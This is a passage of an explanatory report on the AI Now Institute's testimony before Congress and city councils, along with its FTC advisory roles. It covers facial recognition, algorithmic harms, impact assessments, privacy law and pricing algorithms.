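# The AI Now Institute's Testimony to the US Congress and Its Work with Government

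## The institute, its witnesses and how congressional testimony works

The AI Now Institute is a policy research institute in New York that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence and the power of the companies that build it. Between June 2019 and June 2026, its leaders and staff testified nine times before committees of the US Congress, on subjects from facial recognition to the debt behind AI data centers. Three of them have also worked as advisers inside a federal regulator, and others have spoken at city council hearings and sent written comments to authorities in the United States, Europe and Australia.

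The AI Now Institute does both research and advocacy. It describes its work as developing policy to "redirect away from the current trajectory" of AI, by which it means commercial surveillance and the concentration of power in a few firms. Its witnesses bring research and a position to Congress, and most people in the hearing room know that position.

### From a symposium to an independent institute

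AI Now dates itself to 2017, but some accounts use 2016, the year of a symposium that preceded it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under President Obama, organized the symposium on the near-term effects of AI on inequality, labor, ethics and health care. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft Research, and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded a research group at Google, led it. New York University celebrated the institute's launch on November 15, 2017, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, with Crawford and Whittaker as founders and as new members of the university's engineering faculty.

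The institute left the university in mid-2022 and has operated independently since. It is now a nonprofit under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which exempts charities from tax and limits how much they may lobby. In February 2026 it announced a board of directors. The institute's *AI Now Team Updates* lists the members as the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, the journalist Karen Hao and the law professor Veena Dubal.

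Foundations fund AI Now's work. In October 2017, a month before the launch, the Ford Foundation approved $250,000 for the institute to hire someone to guide research on AI and civil rights. The MacArthur Foundation called AI Now "MacArthur-supported" when it reported on Whittaker's first testimony. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, also lists the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations, and describes all four funders as left of center. Its profile is unreliable on other points, giving 2007 as the founding year and still placing the institute at New York University. AI Now takes no money from corporate donors, including technology companies. It says that no funder dictates its findings and that its grants generally support its broad goals, though at least one early grant, Ford's, was for a specific post.

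Three people have given seven of the nine congressional testimonies.

Meredith Whittaker worked at Google for more than a decade and helped organize the 2018 walkout by over 20,000 of its employees. She resigned in July 2019, a few weeks after she first testified. Since September 2022 she has been president of Signal, the nonprofit encrypted messaging service, and she remains AI Now's chief advisor.

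Amba Kak studied law in India and at Oxford, and worked on privacy and net neutrality for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. She joined AI Now in 2019 as director of global policy and has led it since 2022.

Sarah Myers West told the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* that she has a doctorate from the University of Southern California, where she studied the political economy of the technology industry. As of late 2026, she and Kak are still the institute's co-executive directors.

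### What happens at a hearing

Congress does most of its detailed work in committees, all of which are chaired by members of the chamber's majority party. The chair chooses a hearing's subject and date and invites the witnesses, usually after bargaining with the other party over whom to invite.

An invited witness first files written testimony, a full statement that is usually longer and better sourced than her spoken remarks. House committees often want it 24 to 48 hours before the hearing, according to *House Committee Hearings* (2015), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research arm of Congress. In a 2015 invitation letter, the House Oversight Committee allowed a witness to write at "any reasonable length" but required her to bring 70 paper copies to its office. The committee warned against mailing them because security screening would delay the packets by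 a week or more.

At the hearing, each witness has about five minutes to summarize their written testimony. Some committees put witnesses under oath first. When Whittaker appeared in January 2020, Chairwoman Carolyn Maloney swore in all five witnesses together, entered their written testimony into the record and then called on each to speak for five minutes, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020).

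Then the members ask questions. House rules give every member five minutes with each witness, but *House Rules Which Govern the Committee Hearing Process*, a summary of the procedure, notes that committees usually apply the five minutes to the whole panel. Thirty members attended the January 2020 hearing. If each had used all five minutes, questioning would have taken two and a half hours, and a witness would have spoken only when a member addressed her. Members often use part of their time to make statements.

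After the hearing, members can send witnesses written questions, called questions for the record, which the committee prints with the answers in the official record. The answers can include detail that does not fit in a five-minute spoken statement. Senator Richard Blumenthal sent questions to Rashida Richardson, then AI Now's director of policy research, after she testified in June 2019, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019) includes her response. Most of what Whittaker told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology at her first hearing was also in writing, so it is not in the video. In the committee's record of that hearing, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), her spoken statement fills about three printed pages, her written statement about sixteen, and her answers to later questions another three.

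### Why one witness often sits alone

A minority witness is someone the committee's minority party has asked to testify. House rules do not guarantee minority witnesses a place on the main panel, but if most of the minority's committee members request it, the minority gets one additional day of hearings with its own witnesses. Minorities rarely use this rule. It is mainly what the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* guide to minority witnesses calls a "backstop" in case the majority refuses the minority's proposed witnesses.

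The majority usually agrees to invite someone. The Congressional Research Service (2015) wrote that this happened in "the vast majority" of hearings, but softened this to "most hearings" in its November 2025 revision.

The parties negotiate how many witnesses the minority gets, and the majority has the stronger position. The minority can threaten to demand an extra day of hearings, but the threat is weak. According to Brookings' *The minority witness rule explained*, the rule sets the chair no firm deadline for scheduling that day, the chair can add a panel of the majority's own witnesses, and the majority can vote to adjourn if it finds the testimony irrelevant. The Congressional Research Service (2025) confirms the last point, noting that under House rules a committee is "the sole judge of the pertinence" of what it hears. The minority therefore commonly settles for one witness, as two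 technology hearings in the Congress of 2025 and 2026 show. The U.S. House of Representatives record lists the security expert Bruce Schneier as the only minority witness among five at one hearing, and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, one of three witnesses, as the minority witness at the other.

When a transcript shows four witnesses against one, the split reflects who invited them, so a reader cannot infer from it how expert opinion divides. The lone witness also has only one opening statement against four, and majority members can direct their questions to the other witnesses.

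### What testimony can and cannot do

Testimony is not binding, so a committee does not have to respond to a recommendation or act on it. A recommendation becomes law only if members write it into a bill, both chambers pass the bill, and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. Testimony has legal consequences only for the witness, because knowingly lying to a committee is a crime.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, the question period lets a committee "build a public record" and gather information for future action. A member who wants a bill can cite that record, and committee staff can draw on it when they draft. Sometimes the decision to legislate comes before the testimony. At the January 2020 hearing, Maloney announced before any witness had spoken that her committee would introduce a facial recognition bill. In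 such a case, a witness may influence what goes into the bill but can hardly claim credit for its existence. It is also hard to credit an AI Now witness when a later law resembles something the witness proposed, because other groups were often asking for similar things.

### AI Now's appearances before Congress

Besides Whittaker, Kak and West, two staff members have testified: Richardson and Katie J. Wells, a senior fellow who leads the institute's work on AI and health care.

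| Date | Witness | Committee | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 25, 2019 | Rashida Richardson | Senate Commerce, Subcommittee on Communications, Technology, Innovation, and the Internet | Persuasive technology on internet platforms |
| June 26, 2019 | Meredith Whittaker | House Science, Space, and Technology | Societal and ethical implications of AI |
| January 15, 2020 | Meredith Whittaker | House Oversight and Reform | Commercial facial recognition |
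| October 18, 2023 | Amba Kak | House Energy and Commerce, Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce | Data protection and AI |
| December 13, 2023 | Sarah Myers West | Senate Judiciary, Subcommittee on Competition Policy, Antitrust, and Consumer Rights | Algorithms and competition |
| July 11, 2024 | Amba Kak | Senate Commerce | Privacy and AI |
| May 21, 2025 | Amba Kak | House Energy and Commerce | Proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws |
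| June 9, 2026 | Katie J. Wells | House Education and the Workforce, Subcommittee on Workforce Protections | Gig platforms for nurses |
| June 11, 2026 | Sarah Myers West | Senate Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | AI, affordability and the economy |

West's appearance before Congress is the institute's most recent. Its latest approach to Congress was a written statement, the *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026), published on November 13 to oppose a bill on data centers. The institute needs no invitation to publish such a statement and faces no questions on it.

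Republicans controlled the committee at five of these hearings and Democrats at four. AI Now asks for tighter rules on companies, so Democrats probably requested its testimony at most of the five Republican-led hearings.

The table also has a gap of almost four years, from January 2020 to October 2023. During part of that time, the institute's leaders had a more direct route into government.

### Advisers at the Federal Trade Commission

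The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer protection law and shares enforcement of competition law with the Justice Department. In November 2021 its chair, Lina Khan, announced appointments that brought in people from AI Now as advisers on AI. Whittaker, Kak and West all served as advisers. West later told senators that her role covered the effects of AI and other automated technologies across the broader economy. Whittaker's term had ended by early September 2022, when Signal announced her new job, and Kak became AI Now's executive director the same year.

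An adviser to the chair can brief her, comment on drafts and suggest where the staff should look, but has no vote. The FTC has five seats, and a majority of the sitting commissioners must vote to issue a rule or authorize a lawsuit, so the chair cannot do either alone. The advisers' influence therefore depended on Khan's willingness to listen and her ability to persuade her colleagues. A hearing transcript records the witness's name, but advice inside an agency is usually absorbed into the agency's own documents, and outsiders can seldom trace a particular decision to a particular adviser. In its account of itself, AI Now calls the invitation "an honor" and an opportunity for impact, and credits no specific rule or case to the three advisers.

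The posts gave Kak and West experience that most advocates lack, and both introduced themselves to later audiences as former FTC advisers. West's 2026 testimony cites a January 2025 FTC staff report on partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. The obvious worry is that people with a declared position on an industry were advising the agency that polices it, though the commissioners' vote was one check on that.

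AI Now has also commented on policy in writing. It sent comments to the White House Office of Management and Budget on federal guidelines for AI, joined a submission to the European Commission on competition in generative AI, and in 2024 contributed to a "shadow report" responding to a Senate plan for AI policy.

### City councils and the United Nations

The institute's local testimony concerns what governments themselves buy. On September 30, 2024 Kate Brennan, then its associate director, spoke to the New York City Council's technology committee about MyCity, an online portal through which residents reach city services. (AI Now's own notice gives October 1, but both the written testimony and the hearing record have the earlier date.)

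The city planned to develop the portal into a central platform that would also make predictions from residents' data. Brennan objected that such projects let large technology firms "entrench their data advantages using citizen data" (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Associate Director Kate Brennan Testifies*, 2024). She also argued that private contractors escape responsibility when a public AI project fails, citing the portal's chatbot, and that the city was paying for outside contracts when it could have built up its own technical staff. Her remarks lasted 168 seconds and came nearly three hours into the hearing, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Kate Brennan, Associate Director of AI Now Institute* (2024). She spoke in the part open to the general public, a less prestigious setting than a congressional panel. Brennan (2024) set out the case in writing in *Rejecting Corporate Capture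 of New York City's Public AI Infrastructure Projects*.

Alli Finn, who then led the institute's partnerships and strategy, took a similar message to Philadelphia's city council on October 15, 2025. The institute published the testimony as *Public Policymaking on AI: Invest in People, Not in Corporate Power* (AI Now Institute, 2025). In September, Kak had spoken about AI governance before the United Nations General Assembly, according to the institute's list of announcements.

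New York has since become the government AI Now is closest to. Kak served on Zohran Mamdani's transition team after he won the 2025 mayoral election. In early October 2026, Aashna Agarwal, a program associate, spoke for AI Now at a city council hearing on a series of AI bills. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that also testified, called it a "rare council-wide hearing". Two weeks later, Mamdani spoke at the People's AI Assembly, a public event the institute hosted with the media organization More Perfect Union. According to the AI Now Institute, he backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centers at the event.

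## 2019 to 2020: testimony on hidden AI systems and facial recognition

AI Now's first two congressional witnesses, Rashida Richardson and Meredith Whittaker, testified a day apart in June 2019 and asked for nearly the same things. Whittaker's statement to the House Science Committee on June 26 is the fuller account of the institute's position at the time. She argued that companies and governments were using AI to make serious decisions about people who could neither see the systems nor challenge them. This AI was mostly software that scores, sorts or recognizes people.

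### Whittaker's argument for legislation

In *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, Whittaker (2019) began by describing how courts used software to judge who should get bail, employers used it to hire and monitor workers, and state agencies used it to set how much care sick people received. Some of these systems worked worse for women, Black people or transgender people. She did not think correcting the errors would be enough, because even a perfectly accurate system can do harm when an institution uses it to track and control people with little power.

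She then discussed who builds the systems. Neural networks, the technique behind most current AI, had existed for decades, but the supply of data and computing power had grown, and only a handful of companies had enough of either. Start-ups mostly rented their computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, gave the committee a figure that supports her point: the computing power used to train certain AI systems had grown more than 300,000-fold in six years, with industry paying for most of it.

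These companies could also keep outsiders from checking their products, because they treated the workings of a system, and often the contract to supply it, as trade secrets. Whittaker's example was Gaggle, a company that sells schools software to scan students' messages for signs of danger. Much of what it flagged was minor, such as swearing, and in one district it flagged over a dozen students for messages containing the word "gay". Tenants in Brooklyn learned of their landlord's plan to install facial recognition only because their apartments were rent-stabilized, so he had to apply to a state agency. Without that requirement, she noted, they might have found out after he had signed the contract.

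Companies had answered such criticism with ethics codes. Google's code, published in June 2018, promised not to build technology that violates human rights principles. Two months later the press reported, from leaked documents, that Google was developing a censored search engine for China. Employees and human rights groups protested, and Google seems to have dropped the project, but it never explained how the work had fitted its principles. The case shows that outsiders could compare Google's conduct with its promise but had no power to enforce the promise. One case cannot show that codes never restrain companies, and pressure from staff apparently worked here. Whittaker knew of no company code backed by public enforcement, and she concluded that Congress had to legislate.

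### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Whittaker's main example of harm came from Arkansas. The state used an algorithm to calculate how much home care it would give chronically ill patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. She told the committee that an error left many patients with far too little care. Some sat in their own waste, or went hungry because nobody brought them food. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, sued and eventually audited the system. Whittaker argued that the harm might have continued without the lawsuit.

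Colin Lecher's 2018 article for The Verge, which she cites, explains how the system worked. Nurses had previously used their own judgment to set each patient's hours of care. Under the new system, a nurse entered the answers to a long questionnaire, and software used about 60 of them to sort patients into levels of need, each with its own number of hours. The software was closer to a fixed scoring scheme than to machine learning. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. The lawsuit revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and that a vendor had mistakenly installed a version that ignored problems caused by diabetes.

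"An error" is therefore only part of the explanation. The state had replaced a nurse's discretion with fixed levels, so some patients would probably have lost hours even if the code had run perfectly. State judges blocked the new method because the agency had adopted it without proper public notice, not because of the code. Arkansas is therefore a better argument for public review than Whittaker's account suggests. A technical test could have caught the coding mistakes, but patients needed a chance to object to the fixed levels before the state adopted them.

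### Did a risk tool triple immigration detentions?

Her example from immigration enforcement is weaker. Since 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used software to recommend whether to detain an immigrant or release them on bond. ICE modified the software several times to offset its own agents' harshness, according to a 2019 working paper by Robert Koulish and Ernesto Calvo that Whittaker cites. In 2017, ICE changed the tool again so that the tool could only recommend detention. Whittaker called the impact "profound". That year ICE detained over 43,000 immigrants with no criminal history, more than three times as many as the year before.

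The timing fits, but immigration policy changed in the same year. In January 2017 President Trump signed executive orders that widened the groups ICE was to arrest and told officials to stop releasing people while their cases were pending. Whittaker took her figures from a Reuters report whose headline refers to "Trump's Catch-And-Detain Policy".

Arrests also rose. ICE reported that its officers arrested about 37,700 people without criminal convictions in fiscal year 2017, up from about 15,400. ICE uses the tool only after an arrest, so the tool cannot explain that increase. If ICE had kept detaining the same share of the people it arrested, detentions would have risen to about two and a half times their earlier level. This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures do not cover exactly the same people. The smaller remaining rise came from fewer releases, which may also be due more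 to the orders officers received than to the software.

The changed tool looks more like a result of the new policy than the cause of the detentions. This still supports Whittaker's broader point that whoever controls such a tool decides what it recommends. But she presented the software as the cause, and her evidence does not separate its effect from the policy's.

### How the four recommendations would work

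In an algorithmic impact assessment, an agency examines a system's likely effects and asks for public comments before buying it, much like the environmental review before a new highway. The agency repeats the assessment once the system is running. AI Now had published a framework for government agencies in 2018, and Whittaker wanted Congress to require it of private companies too. At the hearing she described three stages: examining the data, design and incentives behind a system; examining the place where it will be used; and consulting the people it will affect.

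In her 2019 testimony, she did not say who could stop a purchase after a bad assessment. She also told the committee that Canada had adopted the framework, which was somewhat overstated. Canada's version is mainly a questionnaire that a government department fills in about its own system, with much less public involvement than AI Now had proposed.

She proposed giving public bodies the right to demand that a vendor waive trade secrecy claims before signing a contract. She also proposed that Congress limit such claims more generally, so that consumer protection agencies could investigate.

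This recommendation met the most direct challenge. Representative Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, said it sounded great but would be difficult in practice, given competition from China. Whittaker replied, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology record, that she did not want companies to open everything to everyone. The waiver would serve independent auditors, researchers studying bias and people examining where a system is in use. Limiting access in this way is more practical, since an auditor can promise confidentiality and competitors never see the code. It is also narrower than "waive trade secrecy" suggests, because people assessed with the system might still not learn how it works.

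Third, she proposed that companies disclose which system they use in decisions about consumers, and who made it. Large technology companies rent their models to other businesses, so an employer may use an Amazon or Google model in rejecting an applicant and never mention it. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT and founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, told the committee about a job applicant who learned only after an interview that AI had been part of it. If companies disclose the product's name, applicants can find out whom to ask why they were rejected, and researchers can connect complaints about the same product.

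Finally, Whittaker, then still at Google, asked for stronger protection for whistleblowers in technology companies and for conscientious objectors, employees who refuse to work on a project for ethical reasons. Many of the projects that Google's staff had protested against were legal, so a law that covers only reports of lawbreaking would not have helped them much. Whittaker explained why whistleblowers are useful to regulators, but did not say which refusals the law should protect.

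The day before, Richardson (2019) had put versions of all four proposals to a Senate Commerce subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Rashida Richardson*, although she did not mention conscientious objectors. She also proposed that the Federal Trade Commission apply truth-in-advertising law to claims about AI. She wanted Congress to revive its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it from 1972 to 1995, and let the office review risky products before release. Finally, she said any accountability report should cover a system's whole supply chain, including its training data, its energy use and the labor behind it.

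Richardson's best example was a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned in 2018. The tool had learned from the company's past hiring and marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". She argued that if Amazon could not fix such a tool, there was little reason to trust the smaller companies selling similar ones.

### Where the House witnesses and members differed

Nobody on Whittaker's panel argued against her directly. Clark named impact assessments as one of the tools he wanted government, industry and universities to develop, but he emphasized measurement. He wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, to test AI systems regularly. Their answers differed when Representative Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, asked how to get developers to build safer products. Clark suggested competitions, for instance for the least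 biased system. Whittaker wanted companies held liable for harm, with the most powerful people in them bearing the most responsibility.

Buolamwini's testimony was closest to Whittaker's. She had tested an Amazon product and found no errors on white men and a 31 percent error rate on women of color. She said a company vice president then made false statements about her research. She proposed a 0.5 percent tax on the revenue of six large technology companies, which would raise more than $4 billion for independent research and for people harmed by AI.

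Georgia Tourassi, who directed a health data institute at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was more hopeful about the technology and described how it was speeding up cancer reporting. She agreed that biased data was a problem. She proposed research funding and testing at the national laboratories, because she expected developers to write code faster than governments could write rules.

Members of both parties accepted that AI systems could be biased. Several Republicans were more concerned that China might overtake the United States and set the standards. Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Brad Sherman, asked about machines more intelligent than people. Buolamwini told Beyer that fear of conscious AI can distract from the harm that "dumb AI" already does. Sherman was not satisfied and said that humans might be the Neanderthals this time, and that present-day failures were no reason to dismiss the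 danger. Clark answered that the institutions needed to measure current systems would also be needed for much stronger ones. Whittaker's four recommendations addressed systems already in use.

### Facial recognition: accuracy standards or a halt

At her second hearing, on January 15, 2020, Whittaker raised the question of whether greater accuracy makes a technology acceptable, which her first hearing had only touched on. In *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2020), she asked Congress to halt government and business use of facial recognition in sensitive areas, including policing, schools, employment and health care, until researchers had fully studied the risks and adequate regulations were in place. She repeated her requests on trade secrecy and impact assessments, and added that affected communities should have "decision making power" over whether anyone uses such systems on them.

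The committee had new evidence from NIST, which had just tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Charles Romine, whose NIST laboratory ran the tests, testified that most algorithms produced more false positives (wrongly matching two different people) for women and for Black and Asian faces. For some algorithms, the false positive rate for Black and Asian faces was 10 to 100 times the rate for white faces. The most accurate algorithms showed much smaller differences.

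Two witnesses reached the opposite conclusion from Whittaker. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said the best systems had little or no bias and were improving every year. He wanted accuracy standards for federal purchases, more NIST testing and a warrant requirement for tracking people's movements, but no bans. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell the technology, also opposed moratoriums. He said New York detectives had used facial recognition to identify, within an hour, a man who left rice cookers in a subway station and caused a bomb scare. He also said that only four of 116 algorithms NIST had tested on police mug shots wrongly matched people more than 1 percent of the time in any demographic group.

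Parker's figure and Romine's are compatible, because an error rate can be a hundred times higher for one group and still be low. Whittaker obscured this when she told the committee that some systems were "100 times less accurate" for Black and Asian people, because the finding concerned only one type of error. But low rates matter more in a large search. At one false match per thousand comparisons, a search of a million photographs would return about a thousand wrong faces.

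Whittaker also had reasons to distrust accuracy tests. One widely used test set consisted of over 13,000 news photographs, of which 77 percent showed men and 81 percent showed light-skinned people, so a system could score well on it and still fail on women and people with darker skin. Building a more diverse set means collecting more photographs of faces, often from people with good reason to refuse. Testing was also voluntary, and Amazon had not submitted its system to NIST, saying it could not adapt the product to the test.

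Her strongest argument is that accurate facial recognition can also do harm, since a landlord who wants to harass tenants is better served by a system that works. Two members from opposing parties agreed with her on this point. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform transcript, Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, predicted that false positives would disappear "within months" and said he worried more about correct identification. Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, said much the same.

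Meadows was too optimistic about the errors. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, praised the Detroit police for their success with facial recognition and submitted a statement from their chief. Six days earlier, Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because of a false match. The case became public that June.

Brenda Leong of the Future of Privacy Forum took a middle position. She wanted companies to get a person's express consent before enrolling their face, with few exceptions. Her organization reports that she also saw "no good justification" for the technology in schools, and on that use she and Whittaker agreed. Castro objected that some uses cannot depend on consent, because a sex offender would not agree to join a database. Whittaker's written testimony also rejected consent as unworkable, but on the grounds that people cannot freely refuse if refusing keeps them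 out of an airport or a school. Yet the AI Now Institute's *US lawmakers concerned by accuracy of facial recognition* reports that she called for consent rules, along with a pause to "let the rest of it catch up". She may have seen consent as a minimum, but she did not reconcile the two statements.

Castro and Parker disagreed with Whittaker about what to do while the evidence was incomplete. They wanted to allow the technology and correct abuses, to keep its benefits. Whittaker wanted to stop it first because she thought institutions rarely dismantle a surveillance system once they have it. Some Democrats took up her approach in the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, which they introduced in June 2020 and reintroduced in 2021 and 2023. The bill targeted government use, not the commercial uses she also wanted to halt, and Congress did not pass it.

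### What became of the four recommendations

By December 2026, none of the four had become a general federal law.

A bill close to the first recommendation already existed when Whittaker testified. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, introduced in April 2019, would have made large companies assess their high-risk automated systems for accuracy, bias and privacy. It would have let each company decide whether to publish the results, which falls well short of the public review AI Now wanted. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2022, 2023 and 2025. The 2022 version added reports to the Federal Trade Commission and a public database of the decisions companies had automated, so it would have met part of the disclosure recommendation too.

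The Science Committee's work led to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021 as part of a defense bill. The act coordinates federal research and required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. These provisions were closer to what Clark and Tourassi had asked for. The committee oversees research agencies, so rules on trade secrets or consumer decisions would mostly have had to come from other committees.

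Impact assessments got furthest inside the federal government. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for federal agencies, published a draft memorandum on their use of AI, and AI Now submitted comments in December. The final version, M-24-10, was issued in March 2024 and required agencies to complete an impact assessment before using AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies also had to test such systems in realistic conditions, keep monitoring them, and stop using any that did not comply unless they obtained a waiver. The draft already included impact assessments, so the requirement did not come from AI Now's comments, although the institute had promoted the idea since 2018.

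In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced this memorandum with M-25-21, which kept impact assessments, testing and monitoring for "high-impact" AI and gave agencies a year to comply. The new memorandum dropped the specific duties to reduce algorithmic discrimination and to let people opt out of AI decisions where practicable. Neither memorandum applies to private companies' own decisions.

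Disclosure rules developed similarly. Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, a practice that began with an executive order in December 2020, but no general federal law makes an employer or landlord name the system and vendor behind a decision. Trade secrecy has changed least. The 2024 memorandum encouraged agencies to get adequate documentation from vendors, which is much weaker than a waiver of trade secrecy.

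Whistleblower protection later gained support, largely because of the more powerful systems that Beyer and Sherman had asked about. In 2024 former OpenAI employees publicly objected to agreements that discouraged them from criticizing the company. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with colleagues from both parties. The bill would protect workers who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of law. California enacted a narrower protection that September, mainly for employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Neither measure addresses employees who decline to build something lawful.

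## 2023 to 2024: testimony on privacy and competition law

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months Congress was asking whether it needed to pass AI-specific laws. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. In three appearances between October 2023 and July 2024, Kak and West argued that Congress should start by finishing the privacy and competition laws it had been debating for years.

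### Finishing the privacy law first

Kak testified before the House subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce on October 18, 2023, for herself and West. In *Safeguarding Data and Innovation*, Kak (2023) described an AI system as a stack of familiar inputs: data, computing power and labor. Existing kinds of law apply to each. Competition law can stop a cloud company from using its dominance against rival AI developers, copyright law can protect the artists whose work trains an image generator, and privacy law can limit the personal data that goes into a model. She argued that Congress should write new rules only for what these laws miss, because starting from scratch would take years and give the largest companies a chance to shape the result.

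Her best evidence was Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in March 2023, which the country's privacy regulator imposed under a law that predated the product. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI agreed to give users more information and let them keep their conversations out of training. American agencies had no comparable law. The case shows that a general privacy law can work quickly on a new product. It is weaker evidence that such a law changes how companies build AI, since OpenAI's main concessions were information and an opt-out.

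Nobody on the panel seems to have opposed her main request. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Continues Exploration of AI Across Sectors* (2023), all the witnesses and members of both parties wanted to build on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA). The full committee had approved that bill 53 to 2 in 2022, but the House never voted on it. Jon Leibowitz, a former chair of the FTC, called for a law "this Congress" in *Why Enacting a Bipartisan Federal Privacy Law Would Lay the Foundation* (2023). By then the House had gone 16 days without a Speaker, and Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, doubted that it could accomplish much.

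### How a data minimization rule works

Of the ADPPA's provisions, Kak most wanted data minimization, a rule that limits what personal data a company may collect, how it may use that data and how long it may keep it. Without such a rule, if a company that sells a voice assistant wants to train a new AI model on its customers' stored recordings, the main constraint is often its own terms of service, which it can rewrite.

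Under the ADPPA, the company would have had to show that its use of the recordings was reasonably necessary and proportionate, either to a service the customer had requested or to a purpose listed in the bill. Recording a question about tomorrow's weather would easily meet this test, because the assistant cannot answer without hearing the question. Keeping the recording for ten years would be much harder to justify. Using it to train an unrelated chatbot would need a separate justification, because that is a new purpose. The rule would apply even if the customer had clicked "I agree". Kak thought this essential at work, where employees can hardly refuse their employer's monitoring software.

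Whether a company may train AI on the data it collects depends on the law's list of permitted purposes. The ADPPA's list included improving the product for which a company had collected the data, so a company could have argued that it was allowed to use data from a voice assistant to train a better one, even if it could not use that data to train a chatbot.

In May 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and using them to improve its algorithm, and Amazon settled for $25 million. Kak cited the case as proof that the principle can be enforced. But the government relied largely on a 1998 law that protects only children under 13, and adults' recordings had much weaker protection.

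Kak also expected the rule to help competition. OpenAI had reportedly trained models on YouTube videos, and Google, which owns YouTube, could add data from Gmail and Google Drive. Reddit, Stack Overflow and X were restricting free use of their data. As public data ran short, private data would become more valuable, and a few companies held most of it. A rule against reusing data for new purposes would stop those companies from pooling all their data.

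### West on pricing algorithms

West testified on competition before the Senate Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee on December 13, 2023. She discussed price-setting software, which can raise prices and coordinate rival sellers who have never made an explicit agreement.

In the best-known example, several landlords give their private rent and vacancy figures to the same software company, whose program recommends a rent to each. The landlords never speak to one another, but each sets its rent with the help of its rivals' data and knows that the others use the program too.

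Rivals may not need to share a program to keep prices high. If two gas stations use separate algorithms that can match any price cut within minutes, neither station gains customers by cutting its price, so both algorithms may learn not to. Economists have produced this result in simulations, though it is harder to demonstrate in real markets.

Such cases are difficult under antitrust law because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic US law against price fixing, forbids only agreements. Sellers may charge high prices or copy a competitor's prices, as long as each seller decides alone. Landlords who share a vendor leave contracts and data transfers from which a court might infer an agreement, but the gas stations leave no such evidence.

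An algorithm can also raise prices without any coordination, by estimating the most that each customer will pay. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, described this to senators the following July, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025). In his example, a streaming service might charge a parent more for a film that both children will accept if it could detect that the parent was flustered. He also said Uber had once studied whether people accept higher fares when their phone batteries are low. Section 1 does not cover this kind of pricing because the seller is acting alone.

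Data minimization, which West and Kak had jointly proposed in October, would make personal pricing harder, since sellers need personal data to set those prices. It would do little about the landlords, because rents and vacancy rates are mostly business data. Senator Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, proposed a more direct remedy in early 2024. Her Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act would let courts presume an agreement when competitors share sensitive, nonpublic data through a pricing algorithm.

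### The Senate's roadmap and the shadow report

Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed "insight forums" on AI outside the committees in late 2023 and published a roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. AI Now and 12 other organizations responded a week later with a "shadow report", Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024). It links to 206 sources and makes demands in eleven areas, from immigration to climate change. On privacy and competition, it makes the same demands as Kak and West, calling for legislation on data minimization and the use of all of competition law to keep the large technology companies from dominating AI.

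The contributors mainly objected to the process. They noted that 41 percent of the forums' participants were affiliated with the technology industry, and that none of the forums were public. The percentage alone does not show that industry controlled the outcome, since most participants came from elsewhere. Their complaint about secrecy is stronger, because outsiders could not see whose arguments persuaded the senators.

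They were less fair to the roadmap itself, which they declined to analyze in depth, calling that "futile." They wrote that it "pledges $32 billion" for AI research and development, but the roadmap could only urge Congress to spend the money. The roadmap also supported a comprehensive federal privacy law that would address data minimization, which AI Now had been asking for. But it left the drafting to the committees, which had already failed to pass such a law several times.

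### Kak's requests to the Senate

Kak testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on July 11, 2024. That April, Maria Cantwell, the committee's Democratic chair, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of its House counterpart, had published a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), a successor to the ADPPA.

Kak asked for a federal privacy law with these parts:

- data minimization, including limits on reusing data for new purposes;
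- rights for individuals to see, correct and delete their data, and to opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care;
- impact assessments by independent reviewers before a product's release, with penalties if a company ignores the results;
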